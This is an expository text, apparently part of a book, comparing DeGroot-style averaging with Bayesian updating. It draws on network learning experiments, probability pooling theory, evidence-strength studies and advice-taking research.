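Constant weights and Bayes' rule lead to different predictions about whose signal will count most, so researchers can test them by giving people signals and controlling who hears whom. Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, put 144 students in Barcelona into groups of four. Each student received a private number equal to a hidden target plus Gaussian noise. For 16 periods, students entered estimates and saw the estimates of the people they could hear, with a diagram of the network always in view. They earned more money the closer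 their estimates were to the target. Each group normally did this for four targets.

Some groups used a ring network, in which everyone heard two neighbours. The Bayesian and DeGroot models both predict a weight of 25 per cent on each signal in the ring, and the data were consistent with that (p = 0.197). The other groups used an unbalanced network, in which all three others heard person 1, who heard only person 4. A Bayesian group would still give each signal a weight of 25 per cent. Under DeGroot's rule with equal weights on everyone heard, person 1's signal would count for 38 per cent and person 2's for only 7 per cent.

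Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, had already run a similar experiment over 12 periods on a different unbalanced network and obtained another result. Brandts and colleagues therefore tested that network too, with 76 students in Valencia. The table shows the percentage weight on each person's signal:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
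| Bayes, either network | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| First network: DeGroot prediction | 38 | 7 | 19 | 36 |
| First network: Brandts and colleagues | 36 | 7 | 22 | 34 |
| Second network: DeGroot prediction | 42 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Second network: Corazzini and colleagues | 27 | 20 | 22 | 31 |
| Second network: Brandts and colleagues | 46 | 3 | 21 | 29 |

In the first network, the estimated weights are very close to DeGroot's. The weight on a person's signal depends on how influential her listeners are as well as how many she has. Persons 3 and 4 are each heard by two other people, but person 4's signal counts for more because one of her listeners is the influential person 1.

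The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The test rejects equal weights (p = 0.038) and doesn't reject DeGroot's (p = 0.136), but there were only 16 groups, and each weight has a standard error of about 5 to 7 percentage points. The weights also describe average estimates over the last eight periods, so we can't tell from them whether any individual used the same weights throughout. Opinions drew closer together, but no group ever agreed exactly.

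Corazzini and colleagues found weights much closer to equality, although they too could reject equality. They concluded that people pay more attention to those who listen to many others. This is sensible up to a point. In the line of three, A should give B's figure more weight after the first round because it rests on more signals than A's. But the rule they fitted to their data does badly on the first network, where it predicts weights of 21, 13, 33 and 33 per cent. The choice of network cannot explain the disagreement between the experiments, since Brandts and colleagues used the same one and found that person 1's signal counted for 46 per cent instead of 27. Some other difference in the procedures must explain it, but neither experiment identifies which.

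Other experiments also find that people have trouble accounting for repeated information. Golub and Jackson cite work by Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv, whose participants updated fairly well in some three-person networks but did worse when they had to judge repeated observations or information of uncertain origin. According to Brandts and colleagues, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that many people treat correlated messages as independent even when there is no network.

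The economists Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri tested in rural India whether a version of DeGroot's model describes learning in networks better than Bayes' rule. Jackson and colleagues cite their work as evidence that once a network contains even a few loops, averaging predicts people's behaviour much better than Bayesian updating does. Loops also make the Bayesian calculation hard, because a signal can reach a listener by several routes, and the listener has to work out which figures reflect the same signal.

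## Updating a probability instead of an estimate

So far the woman has been estimating quantities, but she might also want the probability of a single event, such as this bicycle selling above its guide price. Suppose she and a friend both start at 0.5. She inspects the frame, the friend finds out which dealers plan to bid, and each of them moves to 0.7. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, combining them by Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.845, whereas averaging leaves both people at 0.7, whatever the weights.

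The calculation uses odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the event is going to happen divided by its probability if it isn't. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.7 means odds of 7/3, so each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Together they raise the odds to 49/9, a probability of 49/58. "Independent" here means that for someone who knew whether the bicycle would beat its guide price, neither piece of evidence would help predict the other.

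Gaussian estimates behave differently. When two independent estimates agree, the mean stays where it is and the whole gain goes into the precision. A probability has no second number to hold that gain. If we score the event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its variance is p(1 − p), which p already determines. Stronger evidence can therefore only show up as a change in p. (Averaging can be exact for counts with a beta prior because the unknown there is a long-run share, and the sample size plays the part of the precision.)

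### Adding evidence in log odds

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log odds = old log odds + ℓ

where the log odds are log[p/(1 − p)] and ℓ, which stood for the noise density in earlier sections, is now the log of the likelihood ratio. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0 and 0.7 has log odds of 0.847. Two such pieces of evidence add up to 1.695, which converts back to 0.845.

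If the friend reports only a probability, the woman can recover the friend's ℓ by subtracting the log odds at which the friend started. When they both started from the same log odds L0 and now stand at L1 and L2, the pooled log odds are

L1 + L2 − L0.

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, derive this formula for experts with independent evidence. The last term removes a second copy of the shared starting point, as with the guide price in the previous section. It also means that agreement at 0.7 can support very different conclusions:

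| Both started at | Average | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.845 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.38 |

In the last row, both people have found evidence against the event, and the two pieces together are enough to make it unlikely.

In a published comment on the paper, the statistician Dennis Lindley found it curious that someone would accept either expert's probability alone but not when both experts gave the same one. Dawid and Mortera replied that if the two experts have seen different data, and each set justifies raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, all the data together may well justify a higher figure. If the two sets are independent evidence, the probability would be 0.9.

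### Small amounts of evidence

A probability is related to its log odds L by p = 1/(1 + exp(−L)), and the slope of this curve is p(1 − p). For small ℓ, the probability therefore moves by about

p(1 − p)ℓ.

Suppose the woman learns something that is about 10.5 per cent more likely if the bicycle will beat its guide price than if it won't, so that ℓ is 0.1. If she is at 0.5, she moves by 0.25 × 0.1, to 0.525. If she is at 0.1, she moves by 0.09 × 0.1, to 0.109. Both answers are correct to three decimal places. The approximation is rougher for ℓ = 1, where it gives 0.75 instead of 0.73 if she starts at 0.5, and 0.19 instead of 0.23 if she starts at 0.1.

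The formula resembles the one for weak signals about a quantity, where the estimate shifts by the prior variance times the score. Here the prior variance is p(1 − p), and the score is replaced by ℓ, the change in the log likelihood as the event's value goes from 0 to 1.

So the update is linear in the evidence, as the DeGroot rule is linear in the signal. But it isn't a fixed fraction of the gap between her probability and her friend's. Suppose they both started at 0.5 and she has reached 0.7 on her own evidence. The friend, whose evidence is independent of hers, then reports a probability:

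| Friend says | Gap | Her new probability | Fraction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.78 | −0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.27 |

A friend who assigns a probability of 0.6 is less confident than she is, but learning this should make her more confident, because the friend has also found evidence in favour.

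When two people start from the same probability p0 and each has only a little evidence, their shifts from p0 approximately add. If each has moved from 0.5 to 0.525, the pooled probability is about 0.55. In general, it is close to q1 + q2 − p0, where q1 and q2 are their individual probabilities. Bayes' rule is then approximately linear in q1 and q2, but the weights on q1, q2 and p0 are 1, 1 and −1, so the pooled probability need not lie between q1 and q2.

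### The case for linear pooling

Statisticians and philosophers call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner gave its best-known philosophical defence in a 1981 book on repeated averaging. According to Bradley, they hold that it is the only rational way to combine conflicting judgements. In their view, the resulting consensus is the best summary of the group's information, including what its members know about one another's competence.

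A theorem of Wagner's supports averaging. Suppose a group wants one probability for each of several possible outcomes. The method must work for any set of individual opinions, keep any figure on which everyone agrees, and calculate each outcome's probability only from the individuals' probabilities for that outcome. With three or more outcomes, only a weighted average satisfies all these requirements. (With two outcomes, the median of three people's figures would satisfy them too.)

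The two people who agree on 0.7 should not always keep that figure. Requiring a procedure to preserve agreement is reasonable for a compromise, where members accept a common number in order to make a decision. Bradley points out that they can endorse such a procedure without adopting its output as their own belief. But when people learn from each other, each person's report is evidence for the others, and a rational person has to take all her evidence into account. The theorem therefore supports averaging only as a way to settle on a number for the group, and Lehrer and Wagner claim more than that.

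### When a linear pool is coherent

A pooling formula is coherent if it follows from a single probability distribution over the event and everything the experts might report. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found conditions under which a linear formula passes this test. The decision maker specifies her own probability p and the average figure μ that she expects from each expert, and nothing else about what they might report. If her formula must be consistent with every distribution that has those averages, it has to be linear. With one expert who reports q, it is

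new probability = p + λ(q − μ)

where λ is a weight small enough to keep the result between 0 and 1. Suppose she is at 0.5, expects an optimistic friend to say 0.6 on average, and uses a λ of 0.5. A report of 0.7 moves her to 0.55, and a report of 0.6 leaves her where she was. The weights are the coefficients of a linear regression of the event on the reports, so this is the best linear rule again, applied to probabilities. Dawid and Mortera object that the requirement is extremely strong. It asks one formula to suit a huge class of distributions at once, and they don't see why anyone would impose that.

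Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera defined an expert as someone who once had the same beliefs as you and has since learned more, so that you would adopt her probability if you heard it alone. With two such experts, a linear pool has the form α1q1 + α2q2 + α0p0, where q1 and q2 are the experts' probabilities, p0 is your prior probability, and the weights add up to one. They proved that the three weights cannot all be positive, so the pool cannot be an average that gives positive weight to all three probabilities.

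To see why, suppose two experts' reports each get a weight of 0.4 and your starting probability of 0.5 gets 0.2. If the first expert says 0.6, you should adopt 0.6 until you hear from the second, so the pool must average 0.6 over the second expert's possible reports. Solving 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4q2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 gives an average q2 of 0.65. You therefore expect the second expert's report to be 1.5 times as far from 0.5 as the first's. By the same argument, if the second expert says 0.6, you expect 0.65 from the first. The product of these two factors, 2.25, would be the squared correlation between the experts' reports, but a squared correlation cannot exceed 1.

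Dropping the starting probability doesn't help. If the two experts' weights are both positive and add up to one, each factor is exactly 1, so a plain average of their probabilities is coherent only if the experts always agree.

Several commentators thought this definition of an expert was too narrow. Roger Cooke, who worked with expert probabilities daily, could not recall a real case in which everyone plausibly had the same prior. Simon French noted that combining forecasts helps most when the forecasters think differently, as Keynesian and monetarist economists do. Genest and Schervish proved that if you have information the experts lack, your current beliefs about their reports and the event need not obey any of these restrictions.

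Dawid and Mortera answered that you can still reason from the point before you got that information and count yourself as one more expert. For forecasters who don't share your outlook, they suggest recalibration, which replaces a forecaster's figure with the probability you would hold after hearing only that figure. Recalibration also shows when averaging makes sense. Suppose the woman has no evidence of her own and starts at 0.5, and her friend is overconfident: events the friend puts at 0.9 happen 70 per cent of the time, and those at 0.1 happen 30 per cent. Moving halfway is then the correct response to either report, because the positive weight on her own probability corrects the friend's overconfidence.

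Robert Winkler objected to the weight on the starting probability. He argued that if two weather forecasters both know the historical frequency of rain, a listener who knows nothing else should give her own starting probability no weight. His argument is nearly right when experts estimate a frequency from large samples. If the shared prior is worth four observations and each expert has seen ten more, the starting probability gets a weight of −1/6, but if each has seen 100 more, the weight is only −0.02. When the experts have independent evidence about the event itself, however, the starting log odds always have a weight of −1, however expert the forecasters are. If rain falls on one day in ten and both forecasters say 0.7, the pooled probability is 0.98. Real forecasters mostly look at the same satellite images, so their evidence is not independent and the right answer is much closer to 0.7.

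### Shared evidence and missing evidence

Bradley makes this dependence his main objection. Two scientists who run separate experiments and both report that a hypothesis is probable should change our opinion more than two who ran one experiment together. A linear pool gives the same result in both cases if the weights and reports are the same. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera's Gaussian example lets us calculate the difference. If two equally informative experts both move from 0.5 to 0.7, the pooled log odds are 2 × 0.847/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their evidence given whether the event happens. The pooled probability is 0.845 when ρ is 0, 0.76 when it is 0.5, and 0.7 when it is 1.

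Bradley concedes that people could choose weights that account for dependence, but he complains that the model doesn't tell them how. If two experts agree, though, no choice of non-negative weights adding up to one can help. He also notes that a systematically biased source may deserve a negative weight, which the DeGroot and Lehrer–Wagner models forbid.

Another of his examples doesn't depend on correlation. Suppose the woman knows that the bicycle is a collector's model and gives a probability of 0.3 that its frame is original. Her friend knows that the frame is original and gives a probability of 0.3 that the bicycle is a collector's model. Each therefore gives a probability of 0.3 that it is a collector's model with its original frame. After they share all their probabilities and learn what the other checked, both should be certain that it is, but any average of their two probabilities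 is still 0.3.

The philosopher Katie Steele drew a more moderate conclusion in 2012. According to Romeijn, she proposed that the use of a pooling rule should depend on the context, because the rule doesn't represent how the experts' opinions depend on one another. Romeijn replies that a Bayesian model can always reproduce a given linear pool, even with several people, by updating on one person at a time. But he accepts that the weights used in these updates then depend on the order. If the woman wants final weights of 0.5 for herself, 0.2 for friend A and 0.3 for friend B, she must give B a weight of 0.3 if she hears B last and 0.375 if she hears B first.

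### What a weight could mean

Romeijn also offers an interpretation of the weight itself. Suppose the woman's friend has a firm opinion and will simply say yes or no. The weight w is then

w = P(yes if the event happens) − P(yes if it doesn't).

Romeijn calls this difference truth-conduciveness, a term from work on how juries reach correct verdicts. One way to measure the weight w is to ask how likely the friend is to say no when the true answer is yes, and how likely she is to say yes when the true answer is no. If these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, w is (1 − 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.7.

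This connects trust to beliefs that people can state, but pooling with this weight matches Bayes' rule only if the woman expects the friend's probability to equal her own on average. With these error rates, that is true only if she starts at 1/3, in which case a yes takes her to 0.8 under either method. If she starts at 0.5, a yes takes her to 0.89 by Bayes' rule but to 0.85 by pooling. For the two methods to agree there with w still at 0.7, both of the friend's error rates would have to become 0.15, merely because her own opinion had changed.

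Romeijn's general defence is that the critics assume a common prior and deference to experts, and that both assumptions may be too strict for peers. This answers the claim that positive weights are never coherent, but it doesn't give the woman a reason to use one fixed weight for different starting probabilities, or to average when she and her friend have independent evidence.

### How people respond to weak and strong evidence

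People who update probabilities also have to judge how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) tested how well they do this. In the first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw a green deck and a purple deck of 337 or 1,665 cards. One had mostly diamonds, and the other had mostly spades in the same proportion. A computer picked a deck at random and showed the suit of one card from it, and participants stated the probability that it had picked each deck. Their answers determined their chance of getting a 100-dollar bonus instead of a 10-dollar one.

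The strength of the evidence ranged from ℓ = 0.02 to ℓ = 3. In comparable earlier experiments, the correct answer had never been below 60 per cent, and people had mostly moved too little. Weaker evidence reversed the result. On average, people responded as if the strength were about 0.88 × ℓ^0.76, which implies these answers:

| Actual ℓ | Bayes' rule | Fitted answer | Perceived strength ÷ actual |
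|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.538 | 1.5 |
| 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

Rounding could produce part of this pattern, since someone who rounds 50.5 per cent to 51 doubles the apparent strength of the evidence. A second experiment with another 500 people checked this by also using starting probabilities of 1/3 and 1/4. The pattern remained, and people gave their starting probability almost its full weight (0.98). The pattern also wasn't simply due to a dislike of answering 50 per cent, since 96 per cent of answers were exactly 50 per cent when the card carried no information.

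In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans updated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. The benchmark was a model based on past games. Log odds matter here because a basket that raises a team's chance from 50 to 60 per cent is about as informative as one that raises it from 90 to 93. Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the benchmark weight, but gave fourth-quarter shots, which are more informative about the result, less than two thirds of it.

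The correct probability is unknown in betting and financial markets, so Augenblick and colleagues tested prices using a property of Bayesian beliefs. The expected squared change in a probability equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). For example, if evidence will take someone from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, the squared change is 0.04, and p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.21. In about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of stock index options, prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and tended to move too little close to it. This fits the experiments if early news is weak and late news is strong, but prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

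The proposed explanation applies the DeGroot rule again, this time to the strength of the evidence. People know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they move their estimate of its strength towards a typical value. If the logs of the true strength and of the error in judging it are both Gaussian, the weight they put on their own estimate is the variance of log strength divided by the sum of the two variances, as in the formula for ω. The 0.76 in the fitted curve is this weight. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was larger in people whose answers were more erratic, in early rounds, and in people who did worse on a short reasoning test. These comparisons are correlations, and Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, explain similar patterns by limited attention to the most salient features of a problem, followed by imprecise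 processing.

Under either explanation, people depart from the p(1 − p)ℓ rule when ℓ is small, which is where the rule is most accurate. Halving a small ℓ should halve the change in their probability, but the fitted curve implies a reduction of only about 40 per cent.

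## Measuring the fraction people use

To measure someone's updating fraction, a researcher asks for an estimate, shows a signal and asks for the estimate again. After many such trials, the researcher regresses the change in belief on the gap between the signal and the first belief, which means fitting the straight line

change = a + ω × gap

that leaves the smallest total squared error. The slope estimates the updating fraction, and the intercept a is the change people make when the signal repeats their own figure.

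Suppose the woman values many bicycles and hears a friend's figure for each. She lowers her estimate by 6 euros when the friend is 20 euros below her, lowers it by 2 when they agree, and raises it by 2 when the friend is 20 euros above her. The slope is 0.2 and the intercept is −2. The DeGroot rule has no intercept, but she would produce this one if she were correcting for the friend's figures being 10 euros too high. She might also name a lower price whenever she is asked a second time. A control group that answers twice without a signal would show whether people do that.

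The slope depends on which gaps go into the regression. With a Gaussian prior and Laplace noise of equal scale, the small-signal fraction was 0.525 and the best linear rule used 1/3. If a perfect Bayesian with those distributions heard every figure as often as it naturally occurs, the regression slope would be 1/3 rather than 0.525, because large gaps influence the line most. To find the small-signal fraction, researchers have to plot the average change against the gap and measure the slope near zero.

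The Bayesian account predicts that the plot is straight near zero. If the distributions are Gaussian, it also predicts that the slope equals the prior's share of the total variance. Testing this second prediction requires measuring both variances independently of the updating itself.

### Why the signal should be random

In many studies everyone sees the same signal, such as an official statistic, so the gaps differ only because people's first answers differ. If people with larger gaps are also less sure of themselves, the slope of a line fitted to movements against gaps can misstate the fraction people use. Suppose one person is 10 away from the statistic and moves 1, and another is 30 away and moves 15. Their fractions are 0.1 and 0.5, but the line through the two points has a slope of 0.7, which is larger than either fraction.

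Careless first answers also distort the slope. Suppose a person's recorded first answer is her real belief plus a slip, and the slip doesn't affect her second answer. A slip that makes the first answer too low makes the gap look larger and also makes her seem to move up later. If the true gaps have variance D and the slips have variance S, the expected slope is

(ωD + S)/(D + S),

which is always closer to 1 than ω is. With an ω of 0.2, true gaps with a standard deviation of 20 and slips with one of 10, the slope is 0.36. People who learned nothing would still have a slope of 0.2. A control group helps again, because researchers can regress its changes on the gap to a signal it never saw and find how much of the slope comes from slips.

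A better remedy is to show people one of two signals at random. If half of them see 90 and half see 130, and their average second answers are 98 and 106, the fraction is 8/40, or 0.2. This calculation doesn't use the first answers, so mistakes in them don't affect the result.

Researchers can also randomise the gap by adding a random amount to each person's first answer and presenting the result as advice. This removes the distortion from slips, but the advice then contains no new information. Its error is the person's own error plus independent noise, as with the friend who had overheard the woman's estimate, so the best fraction is zero. Such experiments can test whether people respond linearly, but they can test whether the fraction is right only by the standard of what participants were led to expect.

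### Ratios and mixtures

Psychologists usually calculate a ratio for each answer instead of fitting a line. They divide the change in a person's answer by the gap between the first answer and the advice, and call the result the weight of advice. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, which happened with 2.33 per cent of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice. When the gap is small but not zero, even a small change can produce a very large ratio.

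Many researchers deal with extreme ratios by setting negative ones to 0 and those above 1 to 1, but this biases the average. Suppose a man ignores all advice, and his second answers differ from his first by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. His average adjusted ratio is 0.32 when the advice is 5 away and 0.04 when it is 50 away. He appears to trust nearby advice more than distant advice, although he ignores both. A regression would give a slope of about zero.

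Neither method alone can distinguish averaging from a mixture of ignoring and adopting advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who keeps her own figure 70 per cent of the time and adopts the adviser's the other 30 per cent has an average weight of 0.3 without ever averaging. Her regression slope is also 0.3, and her average response is linear. Only a plot of her individual answers reveals the mixture, because they lie on two lines, one flat and one with a slope of 1.

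The difference affects accuracy. In the bicycle example, with variances of 100 and 400, moving a fifth of the way toward the friend's figure every time gives an expected squared error of 80, while adopting that figure one time in five and ignoring it otherwise gives 160.

### How much weight people give advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 Israeli students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again with their own answer and that of another student, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and gave a final answer. They earned a shekel for each final answer whose error was below average. The average weight on the advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave it a weight below 0.5.

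Yaniv's figures allow a rough test of the variance share. The advisers' average error was 49.6 years. If everyone's errors were independent and had a distribution of the same shape, the squared average errors would be in the same proportion as the variances, which gives these fractions:

| Students | Average error of first answers, years | Variance share | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate half | 46.3 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
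| Less accurate half | 66.0 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| All | 56.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

The less accurate students gave advice more weight, as they should under the formula, but both groups used only about half the right fraction. Errors that students and advisers shared would not explain this, and in the less accurate half they would make the right fraction even larger. The split between the groups is less reliable because Yaniv based it on the same answers, so the more accurate half includes some students who were merely lucky.

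Yaniv also estimated the best weight by using the true date to find it for each answer, which gave an average of 0.44. He calculated that adding the shortfall of 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the students' errors by only another 3 to 6 per cent, after the 15 to 21 per cent reduction they had already achieved by using advice. This fits the earlier result that small mistakes in the fraction have little effect on accuracy.

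Later experiments found a somewhat higher average. The average weight across 129 samples with 17,296 participants is 0.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers they had reason to think were good, 0.38 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those described as poor. The true averages may be lower, since there are signs that studies that found low weights went unpublished, and researchers typically count a move away from advice as zero.

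A low weight on advice can be Bayesian if people think they know more than their advisers. To justify a weight of 0.27, Yaniv's students would have had to believe that another student's errors were typically 1.6 times as large as their own. They would then have been averaging correctly, but with mistaken estimates of the variances.

Two experiments in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) make this defence difficult. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

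In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people across two experiments judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Each person worked with seven artificial advisers, which differed in accuracy and in how well their stated confidence matched it. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial. In the second experiment, they also read a description of each adviser's record and their own. Zonca and colleagues calculated the best possible final answer for every trial from the information the participant had at the time.

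People relied more on better advisers, but they still gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, even when they could see both track records. Not knowing the variances therefore cannot fully explain the error, which was largest with the best advisers. However, the variance share is not quite the right benchmark, because an answer counted as accurate if it was within 10 degrees of the true direction. When two judgements are far apart, choosing one can be more likely to meet that criterion than averaging them.

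### Averaging or choosing

An average weight of 0.3 or 0.4 describes few individual answers. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58 per cent of the weights were about 0.3 or less, 20 per cent were close to one half and 22 per cent were about 0.7 or more. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that the distribution of weights has peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. Some of their participants mostly ignored advice, some consistently averaged and others mixed the two.

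Himmelstein (2022) found the three peaks again in data from three other research projects, and proposed a two-stage model. People first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise then choose a weight. The model lets researchers ask whether, for example, an expert adviser makes people compromise more often or move further when they do.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies varied widely, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised. The DeGroot rule therefore describes the most common response fairly well, but a fitted ω also reflects how often people don't average at all.

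### How the weight changes with distance

If people followed the DeGroot rule, the weight would be the same at every distance. Yaniv tested this in a third experiment, with 76 participants and advice that he constructed by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years from each person's first answer. Multiplying the average weights by the average gaps gives the approximate shifts:

| Gap, years | Weight, more accurate half | Shift, years | Weight, less accurate half | Shift, years |
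|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 18 | 0.31 | 5.5 | 0.38 | 6.7 |
| About 43 | 0.28 | 11.9 | 0.34 | 14.5 |
| About 72 | 0.23 | 16.6 | 0.30 | 21.7 |

As the gap quadrupled, the weight fell by about a quarter and the shift roughly tripled. In a second experiment, Yaniv used other people's real answers as the advice. Among the more accurate half of participants, the weight fell faster, from 0.33 for nearby advice to 0.17 for distant advice, but the less accurate half gave both similar weights. People with several advisers also discount the most distant opinions heavily, according to *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*.

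In the third experiment, people gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the true date than to advice that pointed away from it, even though both kinds were equally far from their first answers. Yaniv suggests that they could remember more evidence in favour of the helpful advice. In Bayesian terms, their priors were lopsided, and a single first answer didn't capture this.

In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) argued that three distances were too few to reveal the shape of the curve. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between 60 pairs of European capitals. A computer generated the advice by changing each first estimate by between 5 and 75 per cent, in steps of 5, but the students believed it came from someone who had ranked seventh out of 100 people in an earlier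 experiment.

The weight was low for the nearest advice, rose steeply and then declined slowly. The students kept their first answer about 80 per cent of the time when the advice was 5 per cent away, and much less often once it was 20 per cent away. The size of the shift grew almost in proportion to the distance, with no sign of shrinking at 75 per cent. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, gave similar results. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* also reports a curved relationship between weight and distance, and a shift that grew steadily with distance.

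So the straight-line prediction does worst at very small gaps, where in theory it should do best. Rounding may be part of the reason. Someone who has guessed 1,000 kilometres and hears 1,050 would have to answer 1,025 to move halfway, and people seldom give such precise guesses. People also gain little by moving. If the right fraction is ω, ignoring a signal at gap d adds (ωd)² to the expected squared error, so ignoring advice that is 5 per cent away adds a hundredth as much as ignoring advice that is 50 per cent away. Even a slight reluctance to do the arithmetic would keep people from moving when the gap is small enough.

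Other experiments have produced conflicting results about advice that is far from a person's own estimate. Love and colleagues cite one in which distant advice got more weight than nearby advice and another in which distance made no difference. They suspected that averages over many people hid different strategies, so they collected enough answers from each of 89 participants to plot everyone separately. Participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a moving pattern, saw a machine's estimate, revised their own and then saw the truth. Some trusted distant recommendations less and some trusted them more, but most did neither, and a simple averaging model best accounted for their behaviour.

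That is the clearest support for a linear response in this research. It comes from a task with many similar trials and immediate feedback, where people could learn how far off the machine usually was. Yaniv's students, by contrast, had a new adviser on every question and never saw the answers.

### Survey experiments that give people facts

Economists use the same method to study beliefs about inflation, house prices or wages. They ask for a belief, show some people a statistic or a forecast, and ask again. Like psychologists, they call the updating fraction a learning rate. Balla-Elliott (2025), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, describes the linear rule as the standard model in this research and says it seems to fit well.

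These studies are better suited to applying the rule than to testing it. Each person usually sees only one signal, so researchers can calculate a person's learning rate but can't tell whether it would be the same if the gap between prior belief and signal were different. Comparing people with different gaps doesn't show this either, because they may also differ in how sure they are.

Most of these researchers want to know how beliefs affect behaviour, and differences in learning rates make that harder to measure. Suppose two homeowners see a forecast of house price growth that is 10 points higher than they both expected. The first has studied the market, so she moves only a tenth of the way to the forecast, but she changes her investment by 4 units for each point she moves. The second moves halfway and changes his investment by 1 unit per point. Together their beliefs move by 6 points and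 their investments by 9 units, so the usual estimate of the effect is 1.5 units per point. This is lower than the average of their two effects, 2.5, because it gives more weight to the person whose belief moved more.

Balla-Elliott's solution is to compare people with the same learning rate, estimate the effect within each group, and average over everyone. This raised the estimated effect in five of six published experiments. For beliefs about earnings and students' choice of subject, the estimate rose from 0.32 to 0.87. For firms' beliefs about economic growth and their employment decisions, it rose from 0.47 to 1.79. In the sixth experiment, about joining protests in Hong Kong, it fell from 0.68 to 0.18, but both estimates were imprecise.

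In most of these experiments, the people who changed their beliefs least were those whose behaviour depended most on their beliefs. Balla-Elliott suggests that people look up what matters to them, so they arrive with precise priors and the Gaussian formula gives them a small fraction. This is indirect evidence that less certain people move more. However, in two of the five experiments he sorted people by the size of the change rather than the fraction, and a small change can also come from a small gap.

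The method can't provide a direct test either, at least when the control group sees no signal. The researcher can't observe how far those people would have moved if they had seen one, and has to infer it. One way is to ask how uncertain they are and assume that the Gaussian formula ranks them correctly, but that assumes the relationship being tested. A direct test would measure each person's uncertainty first, assign a signal of known accuracy at random and then compare the learning rates. But researchers seldom ask about uncertainty in enough detail to do this. According to *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (2022), virtually all studies that measure priors record a single number instead of a distribution.

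### Forecasters whose signals nobody observes

Professional forecasters publish their predictions but not the news behind them, so researchers know the change and not the gap. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found a way round this in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), by comparing the revision with the error that remains. Suppose many forecasters receive independent noisy signals and each moves a fraction ω of the way. The noise averages out, so the average forecast moves ω of the way towards the truth and leaves 1 − ω of the gap. Therefore

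remaining error = [(1 − ω)/ω] × revision

on average. For American forecasts of inflation the multiplier was about 1.2, which implies an ω of about 0.45.

A multiplier above zero means that the average forecast moves too little, but it doesn't imply that any single forecaster is irrational. Each has to allow for the noise in her own signal, while in the average forecast this noise cancels out. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also showed that the same equation holds if 45 per cent of forecasters update fully in each period and the rest don't update at all. Averages of forecasts therefore have the same ambiguity as averages of advice weights.

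### Combining the senses

The variance share predicts the fraction people use much better when the signals come from a person's own senses. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks first measured how precisely people could judge the height of a ridge by sight alone and by touch alone. These measurements gave them the two variances, and so the weights that Bayes' rule prescribes, before they asked anyone to judge the height using both senses.

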